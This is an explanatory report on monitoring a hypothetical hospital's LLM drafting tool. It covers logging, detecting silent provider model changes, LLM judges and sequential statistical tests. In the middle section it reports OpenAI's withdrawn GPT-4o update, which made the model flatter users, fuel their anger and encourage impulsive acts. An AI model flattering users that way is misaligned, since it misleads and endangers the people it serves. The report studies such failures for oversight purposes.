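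When reviewers find an error, they need to know what produced it. The hospital should record the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the draft and the doctor's edits. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format called MedLog, with nine fields for each use of a model, including the user, the patient, the inputs, the outputs and any later outcome. Software opens the record when the model receives a request and adds to it later, so the log includes even failed requests.

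Such records can reveal faults that testing missed. In one of the project's four pilots, a Swiss intensive care unit kept logs of a model that warned of organ failure. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the average risk score was 0.18 when their last blood test was less than 2 hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have been reassured by a low score that reflected old data. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect because it excluded cases with missing measurements.

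Another pilot used a language model to answer questions about sepsis care from patients' records. When the model answered the same question about the same patient repeatedly, its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% on whether the notes showed an infection. Figures like these show how much variation is normal when nothing has changed.

At the invented hospital, the log would be most useful after the heart surgery guideline changed. If it records which version of the guideline each draft was based on, staff can find the patients whose summaries relied on the old one and contact their family doctors. Otherwise, somebody would have to reread every summary written since the change.

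But the same log would contain patients' diagnoses and a record of each doctor's mistakes. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and note that even timestamps and descriptions of activity can help an outsider identify users. Noori and colleagues suggest limiting access by role and storing references to clinical data instead of copies. They would also let a hospital log everything during pilots and after major updates but only a sample at other times, and delete detailed records sooner than summaries.

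A reference to a guideline is useless if somebody has overwritten the file, so the document store must keep old versions. If the hospital logged 5% of drafts, it could trace only about 10 of the 200 heart surgery patients affected each month. A reasonable compromise is to keep small items, such as version numbers and document identifiers, for every draft and the full text for only a sample. The plan should also state who may read doctors' edits and why, since doctors may edit differently if they expect managers to judge them by the log.

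### Monitoring tasks or shared capabilities

The plan so far covers one tool, but a large hospital may have dozens, and a separate plan for each would be expensive. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks that use the same model for the same kind of work, such as summarising or translating.

They imagine an institution with three summarising tools. One summarises hospital stays, another turns conversations with patients into notes, and the third writes discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from the summaries, but too rarely for the problem to stand out in any one tool. Once the institution pools the results, it can see that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then adds a step that shortens the input for all three tools.

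The example is hypothetical and has no figures, but some assumed ones show how pooling could work. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs from each of the three tools every month and normally find missing information in 1% of them. An alarm limit set three standard errors above that baseline is about 3.1% for a single tool. If reviewers find 5 cases in each tool one month, the rate is 2.5% and no tool crosses its limit. The pooled rate is also 2.5%, or 15 cases in 600 outputs, but it triggers an alarm because the limit for 600 outputs is only about 2.2%.

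Pooling can also hide a problem in a single tool. If reviewers find 7 cases in one tool and the usual 2 in each of the others, the first tool's rate of 3.5% crosses its own limit, but the pooled rate of 1.8% does not cross the pooled limit. The hospital should look at both sets of figures, which requires no extra reviews.

Kellogg and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that a correction that helps one task may not help another, and that the fault may lie in the software around one tool rather than in the shared model. They suggest letting automatic measures and LLM judges screen most outputs and having people review the flagged ones, but the judges need regular checks against human reviewers. They say very high-risk tasks, such as recommending treatment with no human checking the advice, will probably still need their own monitoring. For smaller organisations,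 they think basic safety checks and manual review of a simple sample of summaries may be enough.

### Checking the plan for gaps

The NIST report *AI 800-4* (Rao et al., March 2026) divides monitoring into six categories, which the hypothetical hospital can use to check its plan for omissions.

| Category | Question for the hospital | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the drafts still accurate? | Monthly reviews and the reference set |
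| Operational | Do drafts arrive on time? | The IT department's usual software monitoring |
| Human factors | Do doctors still check drafts carefully? | Edit records and checks of signed summaries |
| Security | Could an attacker manipulate the tool or steal the log? | Limits on access to the log, but no security tests |
| Compliance | Does the tool still meet privacy and medical rules? | Rules for the log, but no review of legal duties |
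| Large-scale impacts | Does the tool change care or skills across the hospital? | Practice without AI, but no measure of patient outcomes |

The comparison shows three gaps. The gap in outcomes may be the hardest to fill. IHI warns that linking a tool to events such as readmissions takes a lot of time, data and expertise.

The categories help a hospital decide what to cover, but not which methods to use. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total, and found a lack of trusted standards and guidelines for monitoring methods and tools. Participants were often unsure what to measure, how to set baselines and thresholds, and who was responsible. Their report records what practitioners and researchers said and does not test any methods. Still, the invented hospital has no accepted standard for language models to cite, so it has to explain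 why its 200 reviews and three-standard-error limit suit its own risks.

Health organisations have since begun to publish requirements. In May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, released governance playbooks, which it describes as baseline controls for organisations to adapt (CHAI, 2026). A week later the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification that covers monitoring in one of its five areas, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not validate any particular AI tool.

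## Detecting changes the provider makes to the model

The hospital's monthly reviews would detect a decline whatever its cause, but they could take months to do so. The hospital can detect a change the provider makes to the model much sooner by sending the same test requests every day and comparing the replies.

### How a model changes under the same name

The hospital's software sends text and a model name over the internet and gets text back, but the name may not identify the weights that produced it. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that paying users get in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while its Codex and ChatGPT Work products kept the earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the update, calls them the August and July versions. Although OpenAI announced the change, a log that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not show which version had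 written a draft.

A provider can also compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which makes it cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that providers may switch to lighter models at busy times, move to new hardware or software, or retrain a model to resist new ways of getting round its safety rules.

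Changing a model's standing instructions can have large effects on its behavior, even if its weights stay the same. On three occasions in 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with modified instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Public concern about such changes grew in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They ran the same tests on the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's scores fell sharply on some of the tests, and many readers concluded that the model was getting worse.

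Part of the fall came from a change of format. One test measured how often the model's code ran exactly as delivered, and the June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, even when the code was sound. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A change of format may still matter to a deployer, because if the hospital's software finds the list of medicines by a fixed heading, a new heading could make it miss the list.

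The study provides little evidence about unannounced changes, because OpenAI had labelled the two versions as different. Its approach is also expensive to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues describe a later project, DailyBench, that ran standard tests on five models four times a day. The project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking log probabilities

Log-probability tracking is cheaper because it needs only one token of output, a token being a word or part of a word. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities with the reply. A token that is certain to come next has a log probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. The method works as follows:

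1. Send the same short prompt many times in each of two periods, and ask for a single token in reply. Chauvin and colleagues used the letter "x".
2. For each possible next token, average its log probability over the replies in each period. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average those differences over all the tokens.
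4. Mix the replies from both periods, divide them at random into two groups of the original size, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

Step 3 can be written as

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the two periods. The averaging matters because log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic.

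Suppose the hospital collects ten replies in each of two weeks, and only three tokens appear in the lists. Their averages are −0.4, −1.6 and −2.3 in the first week and −0.7, −1.2 and −2.1 in the second. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so $S$ is 0.3. If only 4 of 1,000 reshuffles give a value of 0.3 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

To test the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. The method could detect a single step of ordinary training. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less, but so were the methods they compared it with.

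The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is the address where one provider serves one model. Each test compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. With the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, hourly tests would raise more than one false alarm a day on an unchanged endpoint. They therefore counted a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

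They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to be the most stable. This is partly because companies that mainly serve open-weight models ran 152 of the 189 endpoints. But those companies' endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes, about 1.1 per endpoint a year, compared with an average of about 0.3 per endpoint across OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes.

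No provider confirmed a change. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely, but it also leaves small changes out of the count.

The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access further. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token requests impossible there.

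### Tests that need only the output text

A deployer without access to log probabilities can compare the replies themselves. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin devised model equality testing, in which the deployer sends a fixed set of prompts several times in each period and counts the positions at which pairs of replies differ. If replies from different periods differ from each other more than replies from the same period do, the model has probably changed. Chauvin and colleagues ran the test with 25 prompts and 50-token replies, and the long replies made it expensive.

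B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), reduces the cost by choosing its prompts carefully. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model should always choose the most probable token. But for a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the servers' arithmetic decide between them. A very small change to the model can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time.

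To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, then later send each prompt three more times. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

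The table compares the methods by AUROC, which here means the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. The yearly costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
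| Model equality testing | Replies of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| B3IT | One-token replies to border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The B3IT figures come from a later experiment with more models, so small differences in score mean little. In that experiment, model equality testing did better at temperature zero, scoring 0.88 for $67 a year, but B3IT was still about 30 times cheaper.

Live tests of B3IT found 8 lasting changes among 53 inexpensive endpoints in 23 days. However, the researchers found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They also could not use B3IT on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first tokens were not visible.

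A deployer that buys access through a reseller can also compare the reseller's replies with the original provider's. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so these choices tend to reveal a substitute. An audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

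### What to do after an alarm

All these tests can detect a change, but they can't show whether it made the model worse. Miao and colleagues found that altered settings could raise an alarm even when the model was the same. A change of model can also be an improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests on medical, legal and financial questions, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer responses containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models it replaced. The update also cut detail that OpenAI considered unnecessary. That might suit most users, but a family doctor may need some of that detail in a discharge summary.

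After an alarm, the hospital in this example should first repeat the test with new requests, then check the provider's notices and its own records for a change that could explain the result. If the alarm persists, the hospital should rerun the 150 cases in its reference set through the whole tool, several times each because drafts vary between runs. Software can immediately check the drafts for refusals, missing headings and unusual lengths. Clinicians then grade them against the existing checklists.

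The cases whose result has changed are the most informative. Suppose 10 of the 150 cases failed at launch. After the update, 3 of those pass but 12 others now fail, for a total of 19 failures. If the update had not affected quality, each of the 15 changed cases would have been equally likely to get better or worse, and the chance of 12 or more getting worse would be about 2%. The hospital should also look at what the 12 have in common. If most involve patients with kidney disease, it may need to act for those patients before it knows the overall error rate.

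Even if the model does well on the reference set, the hospital should have clinicians review an extra batch of current drafts before dismissing the alarm, because the set may not include the kind of case that got worse. If these drafts are sound too, the hospital can collect new reference replies for the change test, so that later comparisons are against the current model.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

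OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how a change got past their checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

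OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

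Before launch, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

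A change-detection test could have shown a deployer when such an update happened, but OpenAI already knew the model had changed and lacked a test for the harm. The hospital's reference set could have the same gap if all its notes are accurate. It should include cases in which a doctor's note confidently states something that the rest of the record contradicts, such as a dose ten times too high, to check whether the tool accepts the error. An agency that explains benefit rules needs cases in which the applicant wrongly believes they are eligible.

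### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's case did not involve a new model. On 5 August 2025, its software began mistakenly sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

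Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The other came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

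Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks, and tries changes on a small group first. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. It has since promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

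A fault that affects so few requests would be very hard for a deployer to detect. At the invented hospital, 0.8% of requests is 32 drafts a month. Even if all 32 contained a significant error, the overall error rate would rise only from 4% to about 4.8%, and the monthly sample would contain 9 or 10 errors instead of 8. Log-probability tracking would do little better, since there is a more than 80% chance that a day's 24 hourly test requests would all miss the faulty servers. User reports are a better source, and Anthropic credits them with helping it isolate the faults.

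A deployer should also send test requests by the same route as its real ones, because a fault can affect some routes more than others. The misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

### Comparable cases in 2026

The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 also came from changes to the software and instructions around the model. Anthropic made these changes on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, and had reversed or fixed all of them by 20 April. One was an instruction to keep replies short, which had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers found the harm only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to those instructions, and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

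Test requests sent directly to the model would have missed all three changes. The hospital should therefore send some test requests through its whole drafting tool and some directly to the model. If the tool's replies change but the model's direct replies don't, the cause is probably in the instructions, the document store or the connected software.

Public notices may not give enough information to act on. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a potential problem with GPT-6.1 Sol on developer interfaces. The first notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could mean slow replies or bad ones. A deployer that reads such a notice can rerun part of its reference set the same day.

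### Fixed versions and retirement

Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. This protects deployers from receiving new weights under an old name and lets them test a new version before switching. There is limited but encouraging evidence that providers keep these versions stable. Chauvin and colleagues tracked one of OpenAI's dated versions, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

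Keeping the model version fixed does not prevent server faults. Anthropic's misrouting affected Claude Sonnet 4 even though the company had not released new weights under that name. The deployer's instructions and documents can also still change, and the model's medical knowledge becomes more out of date over time.

A provider may also stop serving a fixed version. If requests to the old name then fail, staff will notice at once. Redirecting them to another model is more dangerous because the tool keeps working. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. B3IT detected a change on the endpoint, and the company's public change log confirmed the cause. A customer that saw neither the B3IT result nor the change log would have kept attributing the new model's answers to the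 old one.

The hospital should ask the provider how much notice it gives before retiring a version, and whether requests using the old version's name will then fail or go to another version. It should also assign somebody to read the provider's change log. Measuring a baseline for the replacement takes time. If the hospital wants 800 reviewed drafts from the replacement and can review 200 a month, it has to start running the new version in the background on real records four months before the provider retires the old one.

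A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can keep the same weights for as long as it likes. But it then has to find faults like Anthropic's on its own, with far fewer users to report them.

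## Detecting a fall in quality from few expert reviews

The error rate in the hospital's drafts can rise even when the model's provider has changed nothing. Clinicians' reviews measure that rate directly, but 200 a month are too few to reveal a moderate rise quickly. The hospital can also collect cheaper signals from the other 3,800 drafts. Software can compare the patients' records with last year's, doctors can report bad drafts, and an LLM judge can grade every draft. None of these signals reliably measures clinical error, so they are most useful alongside the expert reviews.

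### Measuring changes in the inputs

Most tools that compare texts from two periods begin with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In a method from Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, software sorts the baseline texts into clusters by their embeddings and records the share in each cluster. It then assigns every new text to the nearest cluster and compares the new shares, $q_k$, with the old ones, $p_k$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

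$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

The result is 0 when each cluster's share is the same in both periods and 1 when the two periods have no cluster in common. More clusters make the measure more sensitive, but Gupta and colleagues found little benefit beyond about ten. Several of these researchers worked for the monitoring company Fiddler AI.

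In the invented hospital's bad winter, the share of patients with respiratory infections doubled from 20% to 40%, and the error rate rose. With just two clusters, one for these patients and one for everyone else, the software would compute a divergence of about 0.035. The divergence would be the same if the share that doubled were instead that of a group whose drafts were unusually good, but the error rate would have fallen.

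MAUVE, another measure based on embeddings, gives a score near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they differ greatly. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* used it as the main similarity measure. Random samples from the same pool of prompts scored 0.96, prompts from different user groups scored 0.61, and prompts from different regions scored 0.05. An alarm based on MAUVE would have treated the regional change as far more serious than the change in user group, even though the mismatched models did about equally badly in both cases.

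In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) measured changes in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately. These measures predicted a model's accuracy on unfamiliar text with 48% less error, on average, than distances between embeddings from a fine-tuned model. But the embedding distances were better at ranking individual examples by how well the model was likely to handle them. The hospital might therefore use these distances to find unusual drafts for extra review, but not to estimate the error rate.

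Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate tests for changes in data and losses of performance. A data test asks whether the distribution of cases is the same as before. A performance test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, $\tau$:

$$H_0: M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{now}} \le \tau \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{now}} > \tau$$

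Dolin and colleagues would run the data tests first, then test performance if those found a change. They include a test for changes in the right answer, but it needs expert labels. The order is therefore risky for a hospital that can test only its inputs at the first stage, because it would miss a change like the new heart surgery guideline. An alarm about inputs is a good reason to review more drafts than usual, but the hospital still needs its usual number of reviews when there is no alarm.

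### Feedback from users

Doctors' reports of bad drafts are direct evidence of harm, but the number of reports is a poor measure of the error rate because doctors choose which drafts to report. They can report only the errors they notice, and an invented diagnosis is easier to notice than a missing drug. They also have less time to report errors when the wards are busy.

Suppose that doctors normally report a quarter of the hospital's 160 faulty drafts a month, or 40. In the bad winter there are 200 faulty drafts a month, but the doctors are busier and report only a sixth of them, or about 33. The chart of complaints would show an improvement while the tool was getting worse. A reminder to staff could double the reports without any change in the drafts.

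The hospital should investigate each serious report, but collecting more reports won't remove this bias. A random sample avoids it because the chance that clinicians review a draft doesn't depend on the draft's quality or the doctor's workload.

### LLM judges and their errors

An LLM judge can grade all 4,000 drafts. The hospital would give it each patient's record, the draft and the clinicians' grading rules, and ask whether the draft contains a clinically significant error. Judges can flag sound drafts and pass faulty ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that their verdicts can depend on prompt wording, answer order and gaps in the judge's knowledge, and that most existing systems either treat the verdicts as true or apply rough corrections. A judge with outdated medical knowledge could approve all 200 drafts that give the old stopping date.

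Replacing the judge can change the scores even if the drafts stay the same. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that changing the judge model would probably affect scores for single answers more than comparisons between two answers. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are stricter, as people often assume, by having old and new versions of three open-weight models grade research proposals in machine learning. One new version was clearly more lenient. Another was stricter on specially chosen proposals but showed no clear difference on the wider pool.

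The third replacement, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which changed 59% of the selections in the top 30%. The model still wrote specific comments about each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more of them in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Its scores for computer code were also still useful. A judge that lists errors against a checklist may therefore be safer for the hospital than one that gives a mark out of ten, although the study didn't test discharge summaries.

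Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 calls before anyone relies on a new judge. If its scores have bunched together, the deployer should not use it. If it ranks cases differently, the deployer should have it regrade the old cases too. If all its scores have moved by a similar amount, simple recalibration is enough.

A provider may also change the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks for this by regularly sending the current judge a fixed set of outputs, called anchors, that people have already graded. The hospital could use drafts saved at launch, along with the clinicians' verdicts on them. The tool drafts the reference set's cases again each time, but the anchors stay the same, so a change in the drafting tool can't affect their scores. Any change in how well the judge agrees with the clinicians on the anchors must therefore come from the judge.

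The number of anchors matters. With 200 anchors, and one regraded for every five new items, Li detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. Detection typically took about 500 items, or roughly four days of the hospital's drafts. With 50 anchors, and one regraded for every 20 new items, Li detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In another experiment, Li artificially made the judge harsher, and the smaller set of anchors revealed the change so slowly that the monitor attributed the lower scores to the system rather than the judge in 48 of 60 runs.

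Anchors can't reveal every failure of a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases change. For example, a judge that graded general medical drafts well might grade maternity drafts badly after the hospital opens its maternity unit, while its scores on the old anchors stay the same. Only expert reviews of current drafts would reveal the problem.

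### Combining the judge with expert reviews

A prediction-powered estimate uses the judge's verdicts on all the drafts and corrects them with the experts' verdicts on a random sample. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge flags draft $i$ and 0 if not, and let $Y_i$ be the clinicians' verdict in the same form. With $N$ unreviewed drafts and $n$ reviewed ones, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unreviewed}} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{reviewed}} (Y_i - J_i)$$

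Suppose the judge flags 9% of the 3,800 unreviewed drafts. Among the 200 reviewed drafts, it flags 16 (8%), while clinicians find errors in 12 (6%). The judge's rate is 2 points too high on the reviewed drafts, so the estimated error rate is 9 − 2 = 7%. This is higher than the clinicians' 6% because the judge flagged a larger share of the unreviewed drafts than of the reviewed ones, which suggests that the reviewed sample had a lower error rate than the rest.

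The correction works on average even if the judge is poor. Its quality affects only the precision, which depends on how often the two disagree about individual drafts. In this example they both flag 10 drafts, clinicians alone flag 2 and the judge alone flags 6. The difference $Y_i - J_i$ is therefore 1 for two drafts, −1 for six and 0 for the other 192, which gives it a variance of about 0.040. The standard error is

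$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{3800} + \frac{0.040}{200}} \approx 0.015$$

That is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the 200 expert reviews alone. The 3,800 extra verdicts improve precision about as much as 57 more expert reviews would. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the disagreements in the reviewed sample, so having the judge grade more drafts would hardly help.

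The hospital can get a more precise estimate by giving the judge less weight. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) multiply both of the judge's terms by a weight $\eta$. They calculate $\eta$ from earlier data so that the estimate stays unbiased. If earlier months resembled this one, the best weight would be about 0.52. The estimate would then be 6.5% with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, about as precise as 370 expert reviews without a judge.

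A correction of this kind saves at most half of the expert labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so a weak judge helps least in monitoring a strong model. The limit is a 2025 result by Dorner and colleagues, cited by Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*.

A deployer can also use the judge to choose which drafts the experts read. The estimate remains correct on average if every draft has a known chance of selection and drafts less likely to be chosen get more weight. But reviewing too few of the drafts the judge passes can make the estimate unstable. Suppose clinicians review half of the 360 drafts the judge flags and only 1 in 100 of the 3,640 it passes. Each passed draft they review then represents 100 drafts, so finding one error among them adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimated error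 rate.

Zhou and colleagues found this weakness in a common rule that concentrates reviews on cases where the judge is unsure. The rule needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because it rarely checked cases in which a confident judge might be badly wrong. Their alternative also accounts for how large such a mistake could be. The hospital can protect itself more simply by keeping a large share of its reviews random.

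### The problem of repeated testing

Even a good estimate produces false alarms if staff test it often enough. If the hospital runs twelve independent monthly tests at the usual 5% significance level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

The hospital's three-standard-error limit is much stricter, with a false-alarm risk of about 3.5% a year, but it reacts slowly. False alarms become more common if software repeats an ordinary test after every new review. When Li did this with a standard test on the latest anchor scores, it raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. The test seemed to detect real changes quickly, partly because some of its alarms came before the change.

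Dolin and colleagues argue that the risk of such errors calls for formal tests in clinical monitoring. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch, and they describe existing checks as manual and sporadic. A test with a stated error rate would let a hospital explain why it did or didn't act.

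One alternative is to use models that keep learning. They can adapt quickly, but they usually need many labels, and auditors have to examine a version that constantly changes. Bayesian methods estimate the probability that a change has occurred, but depend on assumptions about how changes arise. Conformal methods, which monitor how unusual new cases look, need fewer assumptions about the data but generally require that the order of cases not matter, which is doubtful in a hospital with seasonal illnesses.

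The paper excludes language models, citing difficulties such as random variation in their outputs. Its argument about performance tests still applies to the drafting tool, because clinicians judge each draft as either faulty or not. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, extends the approach similarly by reducing each interaction to a score and raising an alarm when a statistic based on those scores crosses a threshold.

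Xie also warns that successive interactions can depend on one another. A broken note template might cause 30 faulty drafts in one week. Random sampling would still give a fair estimate for that month, but the monthly rates would vary more than the usual formulas predict. The hospital should check how much the rate varied in normal months before setting its thresholds.

### Tests that remain valid at every look

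A test is anytime-valid if its total false-alarm risk stays below a chosen limit no matter how often staff look at the results or when they stop. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the error rate is too high. If the rate is actually acceptable, the gambler can't expect to profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the gambler's total ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the total after every review and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

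Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 5%. The bet could multiply the money by 1.4 whenever clinicians find a faulty draft and by about 0.979 whenever they find a sound one. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 1.4 + 0.95 \times 0.979 \approx 1$$

so the gambler breaks even on average. At a true error rate of 7%, the money tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 800 reviews, or four months. At 10% it takes about 200 reviews. The test can stop early when the evidence is strong, but it can't make a small rise obvious from a handful of errors.

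Anytime-valid tests can also use bounds on the error rate. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the hospital would calculate the average risk since monitoring began. It would raise an alarm at time $t$ when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average risk so far, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the risk at launch, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the hospital will tolerate. The lower bound is designed to hold every time the hospital checks it, not only on one date fixed in advance. If the lower bound has a 20% chance of ever being wrong and the upper bound has a 5% chance, the chance of a false alarm is at most 25%.

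The baseline bound can be costly. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives

$$U_0 = \hat R_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_0}}$$

where $\hat R_0$ is the measured baseline, $n_0$ is the number of cases behind it and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the added term is 3.9 percentage points. A measured baseline of 4% therefore becomes an upper bound of 7.9%. If the hospital also tolerates a rise of 2 points, even the lower bound on its average error rate must exceed 9.9% before the alarm sounds.

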